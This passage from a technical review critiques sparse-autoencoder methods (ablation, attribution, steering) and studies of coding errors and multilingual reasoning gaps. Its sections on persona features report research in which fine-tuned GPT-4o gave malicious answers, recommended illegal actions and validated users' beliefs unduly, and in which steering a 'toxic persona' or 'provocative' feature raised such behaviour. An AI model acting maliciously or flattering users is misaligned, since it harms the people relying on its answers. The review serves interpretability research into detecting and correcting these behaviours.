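| Pythia-70M, gender features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, unchanged | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, random features ablated | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, gender features ablated | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |

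Retraining Gemma's final classification step on the original biased data, with the features still at zero, raised profession accuracy to 95.0%. Accuracy for the worst group, which is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy, rose to 92.9%.

The random control is weaker than it looks because most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given text, so ablating 55 random ones may change almost nothing. Random features with similar activity on the same biographies would be a harder test. The direction of the change is more persuasive, because general damage would be unlikely to raise one accuracy while moving the other to near 50%, the expected score for a classifier that ignored gender. However, the researchers had built the fault into the training data, so they knew that a removable cause was likely to exist, whereas a developer looking at a low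 benchmark score would not know this.

### Attribution as an estimate of ablation

Ablating every feature individually requires a separate model run for each one. This is impractical with the SAE OpenAI typically uses, which has about 2 million features. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) derives a way to estimate the effects of ablation with less compute.

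They start with a prompt and a completion $C$ that the model wrote in response. The loss $L$ is the negative log-probability of $C$, so a lower loss means a more probable completion. For one token of the prompt, let $u = h \cdot d_i$ be how far the vector points in the feature's direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out the encoder for simplicity and mean-ablate $u$ itself, by replacing it with its average $\bar{u}$ over many prompts. The exact effect is

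$$\Delta L = L(\bar{u}) - L(u)$$

A positive value means that ablation makes the completion less probable, so the direction was contributing to it. Over a short distance almost any smooth function is close to a straight line, which gives

$$L(\bar{u}) \approx L(u) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}(\bar{u} - u)$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. The slope along the feature's direction is then $g \cdot d_i$, and subtracting $L(u)$ from both sides leaves the attribution $\delta_i$:

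$$\Delta L \approx -(g \cdot d_i)(u - \bar{u}) = \delta_i$$

Suppose $u$ is 3, its average is 1, and the slope is −0.2. The attribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so ablation should raise the loss by about 0.4 and multiply the completion's probability by about $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67. One forward and one backward pass give $h$ and $g$ for every token, and computing each feature's attribution then takes only a little arithmetic.

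A feature gets a high attribution only if it is both more active than usual and one the output is sensitive to. The gradient alone picks out the features that could change the output most if activated, whether or not they were active on this prompt, so it is more useful for choosing which features to steer. Attribution is more useful for explaining what produced a particular answer.

To focus on one behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second completion $C'$ to the same prompt that lacks the behaviour, and subtract its attribution. The model computes its activity on the prompt before it writes anything, so $u - \bar{u}$ is the same for both, and

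$$\delta_i(C) - \delta_i(C') = -\big((g_C - g_{C'}) \cdot d_i\big)(u - \bar{u})$$

Contrastive selection on the prompt would find nothing here, because each feature is equally active on the prompt before the good completion and the bad one. The attributions can still differ because the gradients differ. The same calculation would suit a benchmark question that a model answers correctly only some of the time, with the wrong answer as $C$ and the right one as $C'$.

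The estimate fails when the slope changes between $u$ and $\bar{u}$. Suppose the completion's probability is $1/(1+e^{-u})$, with $u = 6$ and $\bar{u} = 0$. Ablation would cut the probability from 99.8% to 50% and raise the loss by 0.69. But the slope of the loss at $u = 6$ is only −0.0025, so the attribution would be 0.015, and the feature would look irrelevant even though the model relies on it completely.

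Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. With ten points, starting at the ablated value, the estimate in this example is 0.85, which is too high but far closer than the simple estimate. Marks and colleagues also used ten points to reduce this error. They found that the simple estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers.

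The choice of attribution method can affect the resulting circuit more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Circuits found by two methods for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits found by one method for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Features chosen by attribution are therefore candidates that have to be confirmed with real interventions.

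### Persona features behind misaligned answers

OpenAI's own work shows why its researchers turned to attribution. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied an odd effect of fine-tuning. When they trained GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They looked for features behind the change in four steps:

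1. They recorded the activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, and adjusted the strength for the most promising so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and studied the texts that activated them.

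The strongest feature was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o toward it raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

A feature's increase in activity was a poor guide to the size of its effect. The nine features with the largest increases didn't make the final list. "Toxic persona" ranked tenth by increase, and the other nine on the list ranked between 31st and 573rd. The researchers repeated the analysis for the 1,000 largest decreases, but they still hadn't tested steering on 99.9% of the dictionary.

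Steering with "toxic persona" alone did not reproduce the factual errors of the models trained on bad advice. It led GPT-4o to recommend illegal actions in 54% of cases in a separate test, but the model's score for factual errors stayed at 0%. The models trained on bad advice scored between 61% and 92% for factual errors.

### OpenAI's attribution study

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing revised the first step of this approach because the features whose activity changes most may not cause the behaviour. The new version selects features by attribution and needs only one model, as long as that model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt. They tested it on two behaviours.

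The first model had learned from inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned. The researchers sampled it to get 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, each pair from the same prompt, and took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and for this model they used 148 pairs. For each model, they also took the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model.

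The researchers then used steering as a separate check on both lists, steering the misaligned model away from each feature and the aligned model toward it. In the first case study, GPT-5 graded the new completions. For both behaviours, more of the features chosen by attribution could change the behaviour in the expected direction than those on the other list, and their average effect was larger. The post charts these results but does not give counts. The charts also mark the typical range of effects from steering with random features, a control missing from several of the studies of reasoning features.

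This is good evidence that the new selection procedure finds more features that can change behaviour. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from attribution itself, because the two lists also use different data, one from pairs of completions by a single model and the other from a comparison of two models. Ranking features by their activity on the good and bad completions would have separated the effect of attribution from that of the data.

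The same feature topped the attribution list in both case studies. It also had the strongest steering effect of all the features tested, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure is presumably in percentage points, since the aligned model had no misaligned behaviour to start with. Three ways of labelling the feature gave different descriptions:

| Evidence for the label | Description |
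|---|---|
| Words that the feature's direction makes more likely | "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "evil" |
| Texts on which the feature is most active | Political argument and emotional public commentary |
| Completions written under steering | Provocative, aggressive and often violent rhetoric |

The researchers called it the "provocative" feature. A standard label, based on the texts that activate it, would have suggested politics, so few people would have examined this feature to find out why a chatbot agrees too readily with its users.

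It is surprising that one feature contributes to both behaviours. But a push toward extreme language may increase many kinds of bad answer, so the feature can't explain what distinguishes undue validation from malice. Both case studies also measured misbehaviour rather than accuracy on a benchmark. A method that finds causes of a change in tone throughout an answer may be less effective at explaining a wrong date, which can depend on a single missing fact.

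### Accurate labels without the expected effect

Attribution and steering are needed partly because a feature's label doesn't reliably predict its effect. Several studies have found features that activate on the text their label describes but have no effect on the model's output, or a different effect from the one the label suggests.

Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained tiny two-block transformers on artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly. For a language of arithmetic expressions, the SAE had a feature that was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. If the model used this feature to count, changing it should have changed how many expressions the model wrote. The researchers fixed the feature at zero, at its highest value and at the negative of that value. Their four examples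 needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote the correct number at every setting. In a small fragment of English, changing a feature active only on adjectives likewise had no visible effect on the parts of speech the model wrote.

In these experiments the second block received only the SAE's reconstruction, so the count can't have bypassed the SAE. Either other features also carried the count, or the second block recomputed it from them. The feature's label described the input correctly, but the feature was neither necessary nor sufficient for counting. Menon and colleagues propose adding a term to the SAE's training loss that rewards features with causal effects, and early results in the same artificial languages were promising.

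In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) audited a toy model and found that ablating some SAE features had no effect. He compressed 32 known features into 8 dimensions and trained SAEs on the result. He matched each of the 22 known features that survived compression to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction, then presented the known feature alone and checked whether its match became active. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were never active, so ablating them changed nothing. In a good SAE, 2 of the 22 were never active.

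The abstract overstates the result by describing the 17 as a share of features that pass the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. SAEs with the weak setting recovered only 11% of the features on average by that standard, and the main text identifies only one of the 17 as meeting it. When Bal retrained the same SAEs with stricter control of randomness, 18 features in the weak one had a match above 0.90, and 3 of those matches were never active. So a feature can closely match another in direction and still sometimes never be active, even in a good SAE. The same audit of an SAE for GPT-2 Small found one feature that was never active among seven matches, which is too few to estimate a rate.

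Bal's two failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy model stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE gave each pair a single feature. That feature activated for one member of the pair but not the other. Ablating it therefore had no effect on the second member, but steering it with a negative sign strongly increased that member and had very little effect on anything else. The encoder never produces negative activations, so the successful steering is weak evidence of what the SAE feature normally does. Researchers who test only by steering could miss this limitation.

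In larger models, a feature can have a clear effect that its label does not describe. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a Gemma 2 2B feature whose label described "AI self-disclaimers" and comparisons with humans. The texts that activated it most strongly contained phrases like "as an AI". On questions such as what fascinates the model, steering away from the feature reduced the share of answers with such disclaimers from 97% to 61%. At the same strength, the share written in a collective "we", which nothing in the label suggested, rose from 6% to 100%, and the text stayed as varied and coherent as before.

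This clean case comes from one feature and 36 answers at each strength. The study's main example, from Qwen3 1.7B, didn't meet the researchers' pre-registered rule, and a search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent case. A broader label, such as "how the model refers to itself", might also cover both effects in Gemma. The result shows that one label can leave out part of an effect, but not how often this happens.

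Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs for three models and measured how well a language model could predict each SAE's activity from its labels and how well the SAE's features worked for steering. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.30, so the SAE with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, the correlation fell to about zero. Good labels are therefore weak evidence that an intervention will be useful.

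### When a push is too strong

Interventions can also give misleading results. For example, strong steering can damage all of a model's output, which may be why Gemma 3 12B scored below chance on GPQA when steered.

A dose curve, which repeats the experiment at several strengths, helps to reveal the problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3 1.7B with features from its SAE and counted certain expressions in the answers:

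| Feature label and outcome | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Humans creating art", answers with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| "AI self-disclaimer", answers with disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The first curve rises almost steadily, as expected for a feature that promotes philosophical talk. The second falls on both sides of its peak. At +500, a contemplative voice replaced many of the disclaimers, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A third feature produced a similar hump because the model's output broke down, with 89% of the model's answers at +1000 being loops or nonsense.

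The researcher therefore has to measure the quality of the text as well as the outcome. Standard detectors, which look for very short answers or one word repeated many times, flagged none of the 96 answers at +500. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen detected the breakdown by measuring how varied the vocabulary was. For a benchmark, the researcher could also count answers in the wrong format and report accuracy separately for the valid ones. An effect that appears at low strength, while the text is still normal, is much better evidence than one that appears only near breakdown.

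A matched random control is another test of the same concern. The random direction has to change the vector as much as the feature does, because a smaller change would be expected to do less harm. Adding several features together makes a larger change than adding one. Three unit directions at right angles sum to a vector of length $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so a fair random direction needs 1.73 times the strength used for each feature.

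### Other components can compensate

Ablating a feature can also have too little effect to show that the feature matters. Suppose 60 wrong answers depend on the model representing a date, and either of two features carries enough information to cause the error. Ablating only one feature corrects none of the answers, but ablating both corrects all 60. A researcher who tests one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. Attribution can also miss both features, because each one's slope is small while the other is active.

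*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tests ablation in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some SAE features responded strongly to particular names. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name by about 0.7 logits, but the model still completed 98% of prompts correctly when fifteen were ablated at once.

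Part of the reason is the size of the model's lead. Its average preference for the right name was 3.73 logits, or odds of about 42 to 1. Losing 0.7 logits roughly halves the odds to 21 to 1, so the model still gives the same answer. Counting only right and wrong answers would miss this effect, so researchers should also record the change in log-probability. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the model's activity, so the names may also be represented elsewhere.

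Ablating several features together is the natural way to check whether some compensate for the loss of others, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A list of 100 candidates contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. It makes sense to start with features that respond to the same concept, but a feature outside the list may still carry the same information. Munigety also found that the features' effects weakened considerably on new names and reworded prompts, even when their activity patterns stayed similar. A feature should therefore also pass its causal test on prompts that were not used to find it.

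### One direction, several effects

Mueller and colleagues found that changing a single feature often affects several concepts at once. For example, ablating a "historical dates" feature that combines dates and history wouldn't show which of the two had affected accuracy.

As a control, the researcher runs the same ablation on history questions without dates, dated questions about other subjects, and an unrelated task such as arithmetic. If accuracy changes equally on all of them, the feature has a general role, as the large components did in Li and Subramani's study. If accuracy changes only on dated questions, in history and other subjects, the label "dates" becomes much more credible. The control tasks should have similar accuracy before the ablation, because if the model already scores near chance on a task, ablation can't lower its accuracy much.

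### Features that act only together

Some effects may appear only when several features are changed at once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen experimented with three Qwen features labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". The model still wrote intact recipes and instructions for changing a tyre when they suppressed any one of these features at a strength of −500. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

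The researchers ran two good controls. The three features had produced such codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the vector about as much produced them in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features, chosen to shift the vector by the same distance, produced none in 360. The peculiar codes therefore seem to come from these particular features and not from the size of the shift.

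Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing with real content, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. More than 90% of the answers had no codes, and the other five sets caused more ordinary breakdown, in 8% to 54% of answers compared with 4%. The contrast with a single feature is also weaker at equal distortion, where suppressing "philosophy-of-mind" alone produced codes in 1 of 90 answers. The Gemma result is stronger because amplifying three features together broke 58% of answers to unrelated requests, while amplifying one of them at the same coefficient broke none and amplifying random directions of equal combined size broke 1.7%.

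## Testing two performance gaps: faulty code and low-resource languages

Two studies start with a benchmark score and end with an intervention in the model. One examines a small model's programming errors, and the other examines problems that two larger models solve in English but not in languages such as Thai, Korean or Vietnamese. In both, steering corrected some wrong answers, and the researchers present this as causal evidence.

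### An alarm that flags almost everything

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the base version of Gemma 2 2B on MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contains a description and three test cases, and a program counts as correct if it passes all three. They used half the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the remaining 40% to measure results. This split guards better than most of the designs described so far against choices that looked good only by chance.

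They recorded each feature's activity at the last token of the prompt and ranked the features in two ways. For prediction, they took the features with the largest t-statistics. For steering, they used a separation score, which is the share of correct programs for which a feature is active minus the share of incorrect programs for which it is active. A feature that is active for 40% of correct programs and 18% of incorrect ones would score 0.22.

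| Role | Layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts right programs | 16 | t = 5.09 |
| Predicts wrong programs | 19 | t = 5.68 |
| Steers toward right programs | 16 | separation = 0.221 |
| Steers toward wrong programs | 25 | separation = 0.201 |

The t-statistics overstate the evidence. The search covered more than 400,000 features across 26 layers, and the largest t-statistic among that many unrelated features would typically be about 4.6. The formula also calculates the spread from only the prompts on which a feature is active, but divides by the total number of prompts. For a feature active on a fifth of the prompts, this more than doubles $t$.

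The results on the held-out problems are therefore more informative. Both predictors had an AUC of about 0.6, which is a weak link, yet the predictor of wrong programs had an F1 of 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng call it reliable. F1 depends heavily on how common errors are, and this model failed 70% of the problems. The published percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, 116 right and 272 wrong, which gives these counts:

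| | Programs flagged | Faulty programs among them | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor | 381 | 268 | 0.821 |
| Flagging every program | 388 | 272 | 0.824 |

The error predictor leaves only seven programs unflagged, and four of those are faulty. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that an uninformative classifier maximizes its expected F1 by labelling everything positive. The predictor of correct programs, which Tahimic and Cheng consider a failure, had an F1 of 0.504. Labelling every program correct would give 0.460, so this feature did better against its baseline than the error predictor did. Their conclusion that the model represents errors but not correctness seems to come from the programs' 70% failure rate.

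The researchers also say that the error feature detects anomalies characteristic of faulty code, but they measured its activity before the model had written any code, so the feature can respond only to the problem and its tests. The obvious explanation is that it responds to the problem's difficulty. F1 rose to 0.986 when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose its words more randomly. The feature's activity on the prompt is the same at every temperature, so F1 probably rose because more programs failed. If about 97% failed at the highest temperature, flagging every program would also score 0.986.

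A later study, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), examined finished programs instead. Without using an SAE, the researchers looked for a direction in the activity of four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used it to pick the right program out of four. With the method that worked best on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use software libraries, the direction picked correctly 71–75% of the time for Mistral, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. The figure fell to 36–41% when the researchers fitted the direction on an extended version of MBPP. They also built pairs of programs that differed only in the fault to get a cleaner direction, but this didn't help. A signal of code correctness found on one benchmark may therefore work poorly on another, and Tahimic and Cheng tested only MBPP.

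### Eleven programs fixed, seventeen broken

Tahimic and Cheng added 29 units of the chosen feature's direction to steer the model toward correct programs. They report that this fixed 4.04% of errors and corrupted 14.66% of correct code. These percentages are consistent with 11 of the 272 incorrect programs and 17 of the 116 correct ones, which would lower the number of correct programs from 116 to 110, or from 29.9% to 28.4% of all programs.

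If the two rates stayed the same for a model with accuracy $a$, constant steering would change its accuracy by

$$0.0404\,(1-a) - 0.1466\,a = 0.0404 - 0.187\,a$$

This is negative once $a$ exceeds 0.216. Constant steering would help only a model that gets fewer than about 22% of the problems right, and a model that gets 80% right would lose 11 points.

McNemar's test compares two runs on the same problems using only the answers that changed. Here, 17 changed for the worse and 11 for the better (p ≈ 0.35), so even the net loss could be chance. Tahimic and Cheng report p < 0.001 for the correction rate. One of their two comparisons is with the unsteered model, which can't correct anything because it writes the same program every time, so a single corrected program would be enough to rule out that baseline. They also set the steering strength to maximise corrections, without counting the programs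 it broke.

Their second experiment allows a rough comparison with an unrelated feature. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along a particular feature's direction. They did this for both steering features and for a control feature from layer 1 that didn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

| Change to the model | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
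|---|---|---|
| Steering toward right programs | 11 of 272 (4.0%) | 17 of 116 (14.7%) |
| Removing the "right" direction | Not given | 97 of 116 (83.6%) |
| Removing the "wrong" direction | 6 of 272 (2.2%) | Not given |
| Removing the control direction | 15 of 272 (5.5%) | 22 of 116 (19.0%) |

Removing an irrelevant direction fixed more programs than steering with the chosen one. The two interventions aren't matched in size, but it seems that some programs are so close to passing or failing that almost any disturbance can change the outcome. If so, subtracting a proper control may leave little of the 4%.

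The 83.6% is far above the control, so the effect is clearly real. However, the damaged model wrote comments or nothing at all, and the direction mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. The model apparently needs this direction to write any code, and an empty answer fails the tests just as a wrong one does. Counting how many of the broken programs still ran would help to separate wrong answers from empty ones.

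The study's closest test of whether a feature causes errors was removing the "wrong" direction. If that feature had been causing errors, removing it should have fixed more programs than removing the control did, but it fixed fewer. Steering toward it made the model repeat the digit 8. Tahimic and Cheng acknowledge that they didn't find an effective feature for wrong code.

### Why good predictors are often poor levers

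The study used one pair of features to predict and another to steer, partly because the researchers ranked features by a different measure for each task. They never intervened on the predictive features, so the results don't show whether those features could have changed the code. Other research suggests that the features that predict well are often different from those that steer well.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B two scores. The input score is high when the words that activate a feature are also the words its direction promotes. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured whether those words became more probable. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores, features in late layers tended to have high output scores, and few features scored high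 on both. One feature was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Keeping only features with high output scores improved steering from 0.293 to 0.546 on a standard test for Gemma 2 9B, though prompting the model scored 1.075. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best to steer.

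Multiple-choice questions make the difference easy to express. Let $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ be the directions that raise the scores of the right letter and the strongest wrong letter. A feature with activity $z$ and direction $d$ changes the right letter's lead directly by about

$$z\; d \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

If $d$ is orthogonal to the difference, the feature's direct effect is zero, even if the feature is strongly active on every hard question and predicts errors very well. It might still affect the output through later layers, so an intervention is necessary to check.

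In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used this formula to choose features in Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets. They first removed features that depended too much on the prompt template, the answer letters, the order of the options or the topic. They then changed one feature at a time on held-out questions, using random features that were active on the test questions as controls.

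Changing the selected features shifted the correct letter's lead more than the controls did, and corrected more wrong answers. But corrections were rare, and the same change could help under one prompt format or answer order and harm under another. The researchers also adapted an existing method that predicts errors well, but 95.5% of the features it used failed their screening. They conclude that the features they found reflect competition between answers in a particular context, not the mechanism behind the errors.

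The feature claim requires one feature that is both a predictor and a lever, and the code study didn't find one.

Tahimic and Cheng propose combining the two kinds by steering only when the predictor expects an error. With their threshold, this would hardly help, because the predictor flags all but three of the 116 correct programs. At the same correction and corruption rates, steering would raise accuracy only if fewer than 22% of the flagged programs were correct. Even a perfect predictor would add only 11 correct programs, or 2.8 percentage points.

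### Features from problems solved in English

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, start from the idea that a model may possess a skill but fail to use it fully in some languages. They studied Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both instruction-tuned, with SAEs at layer 20. For each pair of languages, such as English and Korean, they chose features in four steps:

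1. They collected the problems that the model solved in English but failed in Korean.
2. At every token of both solutions, they noted the single most active feature.
3. They kept features that came top somewhere in the English solutions but nowhere in the Korean ones.
4. They ranked these by the number of English solutions they appeared in, then dropped the top half, as likely to be general writing patterns, and the last tenth.

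Using the same problems in both languages removes differences in topic and mathematical difficulty. But every English solution in the comparison is right and every Korean one is wrong, so a feature could qualify because it is associated with correct solutions or because it is associated with English. Adding correct Korean solutions and incorrect English ones would help separate these two explanations. The researchers checked the 28 features for the English–Korean pair and found that three responded only to English words ("of", "the" and "to"), while the other 25, including some for quantities and totals, were active in both languages.

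For steering, they compared each feature's average activity in correct English and correct Korean solutions, and added the difference at every token the model wrote:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{f} w_f\, d_f, \qquad w_f = \bar{z}_f^{\,\text{English}} - \bar{z}_f^{\,\text{Korean}}$$

Suppose a feature averages 0.6 in English and 0.4 in Korean, so $w_f$ is 0.2. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ raises the Korean average to the English level. Steering with $\alpha = 5$ raises it to 1.4, more than twice the English level. Only $\alpha = 1$ would test what happens when the features are as active in Korean as in English. The paper doesn't report which $\alpha$ produced its results.

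### A gain of two or three points everywhere

Song and colleagues measure success by the recovery rate, the share of the gap that steering closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - \text{original accuracy}}{\text{English accuracy} - \text{original accuracy}}$$

These are the results on 311 problems from MATH500, for which English accuracy was 56.91% for Gemma and 73.63% for Qwen:

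| Model and language | Original | Steered | Problems gained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Thai | 48.23% | 49.20% | 3 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Korean | 49.20% | 52.41% | 10 | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Vietnamese | 48.23% | 51.77% | 11 | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Thai | 60.77% | 63.70% | 9 | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Korean | 64.95% | 66.60% | 5 | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Vietnamese | 63.67% | 66.56% | 9 | 29% |

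A recovery rate can be high just because the gap is small. On MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems, Gemma's accuracy in Thai rose from 78.4% to 82.4% whether the features came from English or Spanish. The recovery rate is 36% for English and 59% for Spanish, because Gemma is less accurate in Spanish than in English and so the gap between Spanish and Thai is smaller.

The paper's conclusion says that steering closes 25–33% of the gap across two models and three benchmarks. That range fits only Gemma on the two maths benchmarks. Averaging over languages, with English as the reference, gives a wider range:

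| Model and benchmark | Average gap | Average gain | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH500 | 8.4 points | 2.6 points | 31% |
| Gemma, MGSM | 12.8 points | 3.2 points | 25% |
| Gemma, psychology questions | 32.4 points | 2.5 points | 8% |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 10.5 points | 2.5 points | 24% |
| Qwen, MGSM | 36.8 points | 2.1 points | 6% |
| Qwen, psychology questions | 23.2 points | 2.4 points | 10% |

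The gain is between 2 and 3.2 points in every row, although the gaps range from 8 to 37 points. If steering supplied what the weaker languages lacked, larger gaps would probably bring larger gains. A nearly constant gain looks more like a small general boost. Steering English in the same way would test this, because a boost that raised English equally wouldn't explain the gap. Song and colleagues never steered English toward higher accuracy.

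Accuracy rose in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark, reference language and target language, which is still evidence that steering has some effect. However, the researchers used the same problems to choose the features and to test them. If they also tuned $\alpha$ on those problems, small gains in every combination would be less surprising.

The closest thing to a fresh test used features chosen for Korean on Bengali and Telugu. Gemma's MGSM accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.8% in Bengali, a gain of eight problems, and from 74.4% to 74.8% in Telugu, a gain of one. MGSM translates the same problems into every language, so this doesn't test the features on new problems.

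### Random features did better in Vietnamese

For Gemma on MATH500, Song and colleagues compared their features with several alternatives:

| Steering | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.23% | 49.20% | 48.23% |
| Selected features | 49.20% | 52.41% | 51.77% |
| Random features, equal number | 47.80% | 46.84% | 52.30% |
| Selected features, reversed | 46.62% | 47.27% | 46.95% |
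| Most frequent candidates | 45.98% | 45.66% | 47.91% |

In Vietnamese, random features closed 47% of the gap, compared with 41% for the selected ones. Song and colleagues write that random features don't reproduce the same consistent improvement. That is true across the three languages together, but the evidence for the selected features comes mostly from Korean, where they beat the random ones by 5.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in Thai.

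An accuracy score measured on 311 problems has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. This figure is too crude for comparing two runs on the same problems, because most answers don't change between runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference problem by problem, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that also averaging over repeated answers to each problem can reveal differences several times smaller.

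Song and colleagues report no paired test, no error bars and no count of the solutions that steering broke. For Korean, the net gain is ten problems. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.04 if steering fixed 15 and broke 5, but just over 0.05 if it fixed 16 and broke 6. Steering changes the model at every token of a long solution, so it could easily have broken more than five. The net gain of three for Thai couldn't be significant even if steering broke nothing.

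The paper doesn't say how many random sets it used. The random scores don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 311, but five of the six, including those for ablation, are consistent with an average over three sets. If the researchers did use three, it would be valuable to know how much the scores varied between them. Even the averages differ from the unsteered scores by −2.4 to +4.1 points, a wider range than the selected features' gains of 1.0 to 3.5 points.

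The ablation results are stronger. When Song and colleagues suppressed the selected features while Gemma solved the problems in English, accuracy fell from 56.91% to 54.02% for the Thai set, 50.16% for the Korean set and 52.09% for the Vietnamese set. Suppressing random features instead lowered it to 55.16%, 55.09% and 55.52%, respectively. Accuracy was therefore 1.1, 4.9 and 3.4 points lower with the selected features suppressed than with random ones suppressed.

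This makes it plausible that Gemma uses some of these features when it solves problems in English. But each selected feature was the most active one at some point in an English solution, so random features with similar activity would be a fairer control. And even if English solutions depend on these features, Gemma could still fail the Korean problems for some other reason.

### How much of each gap do the features explain?

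In the code study, removing the chosen feature fixed 11 wrong programs, so the feature explains at most 4% of the failures. Removing the control direction fixed more programs, which means the share that depends specifically on the chosen feature could be zero.

For Gemma on MATH500, the selected features closed 31% of the average gap and the random ones closed 5%, a difference of 2.1 points, or 26% of the gap. If a fifth of the answers changed between runs, and errors in the three languages were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.5 points. The true share could then be anywhere from zero to about 60% of the gap. Errors on translations of the same problems are probably related, which would widen the range.

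Even a precise recovery rate would measure how well a remedy works. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tried a different one. They used models that translate a question into English for themselves and then reason in English, and inserted a correct English translation at the start of the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on easier maths problems, accuracy changed as follows:

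| | English | Korean | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 29.3% |
| With the translation | 95.2% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Recovery | – | 41% | 61% | 87% |

English accuracy didn't rise, so the improvement isn't general. Kang and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from models failing to understand the question. They also found a correlation of 0.95 between how well models translate a language and how well they reason in it. Song and colleagues used different models, which reasoned in the target language, so the recovery rates aren't directly comparable.

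The two explanations could also describe the same failure. If Gemma misreads a Korean problem, its features for quantities and totals may be less active as a result. Increasing their activation might then help a little without correcting the misreading. Recovery rates don't have to add up to 100%, since two different remedies could each close 60% of the same gap.

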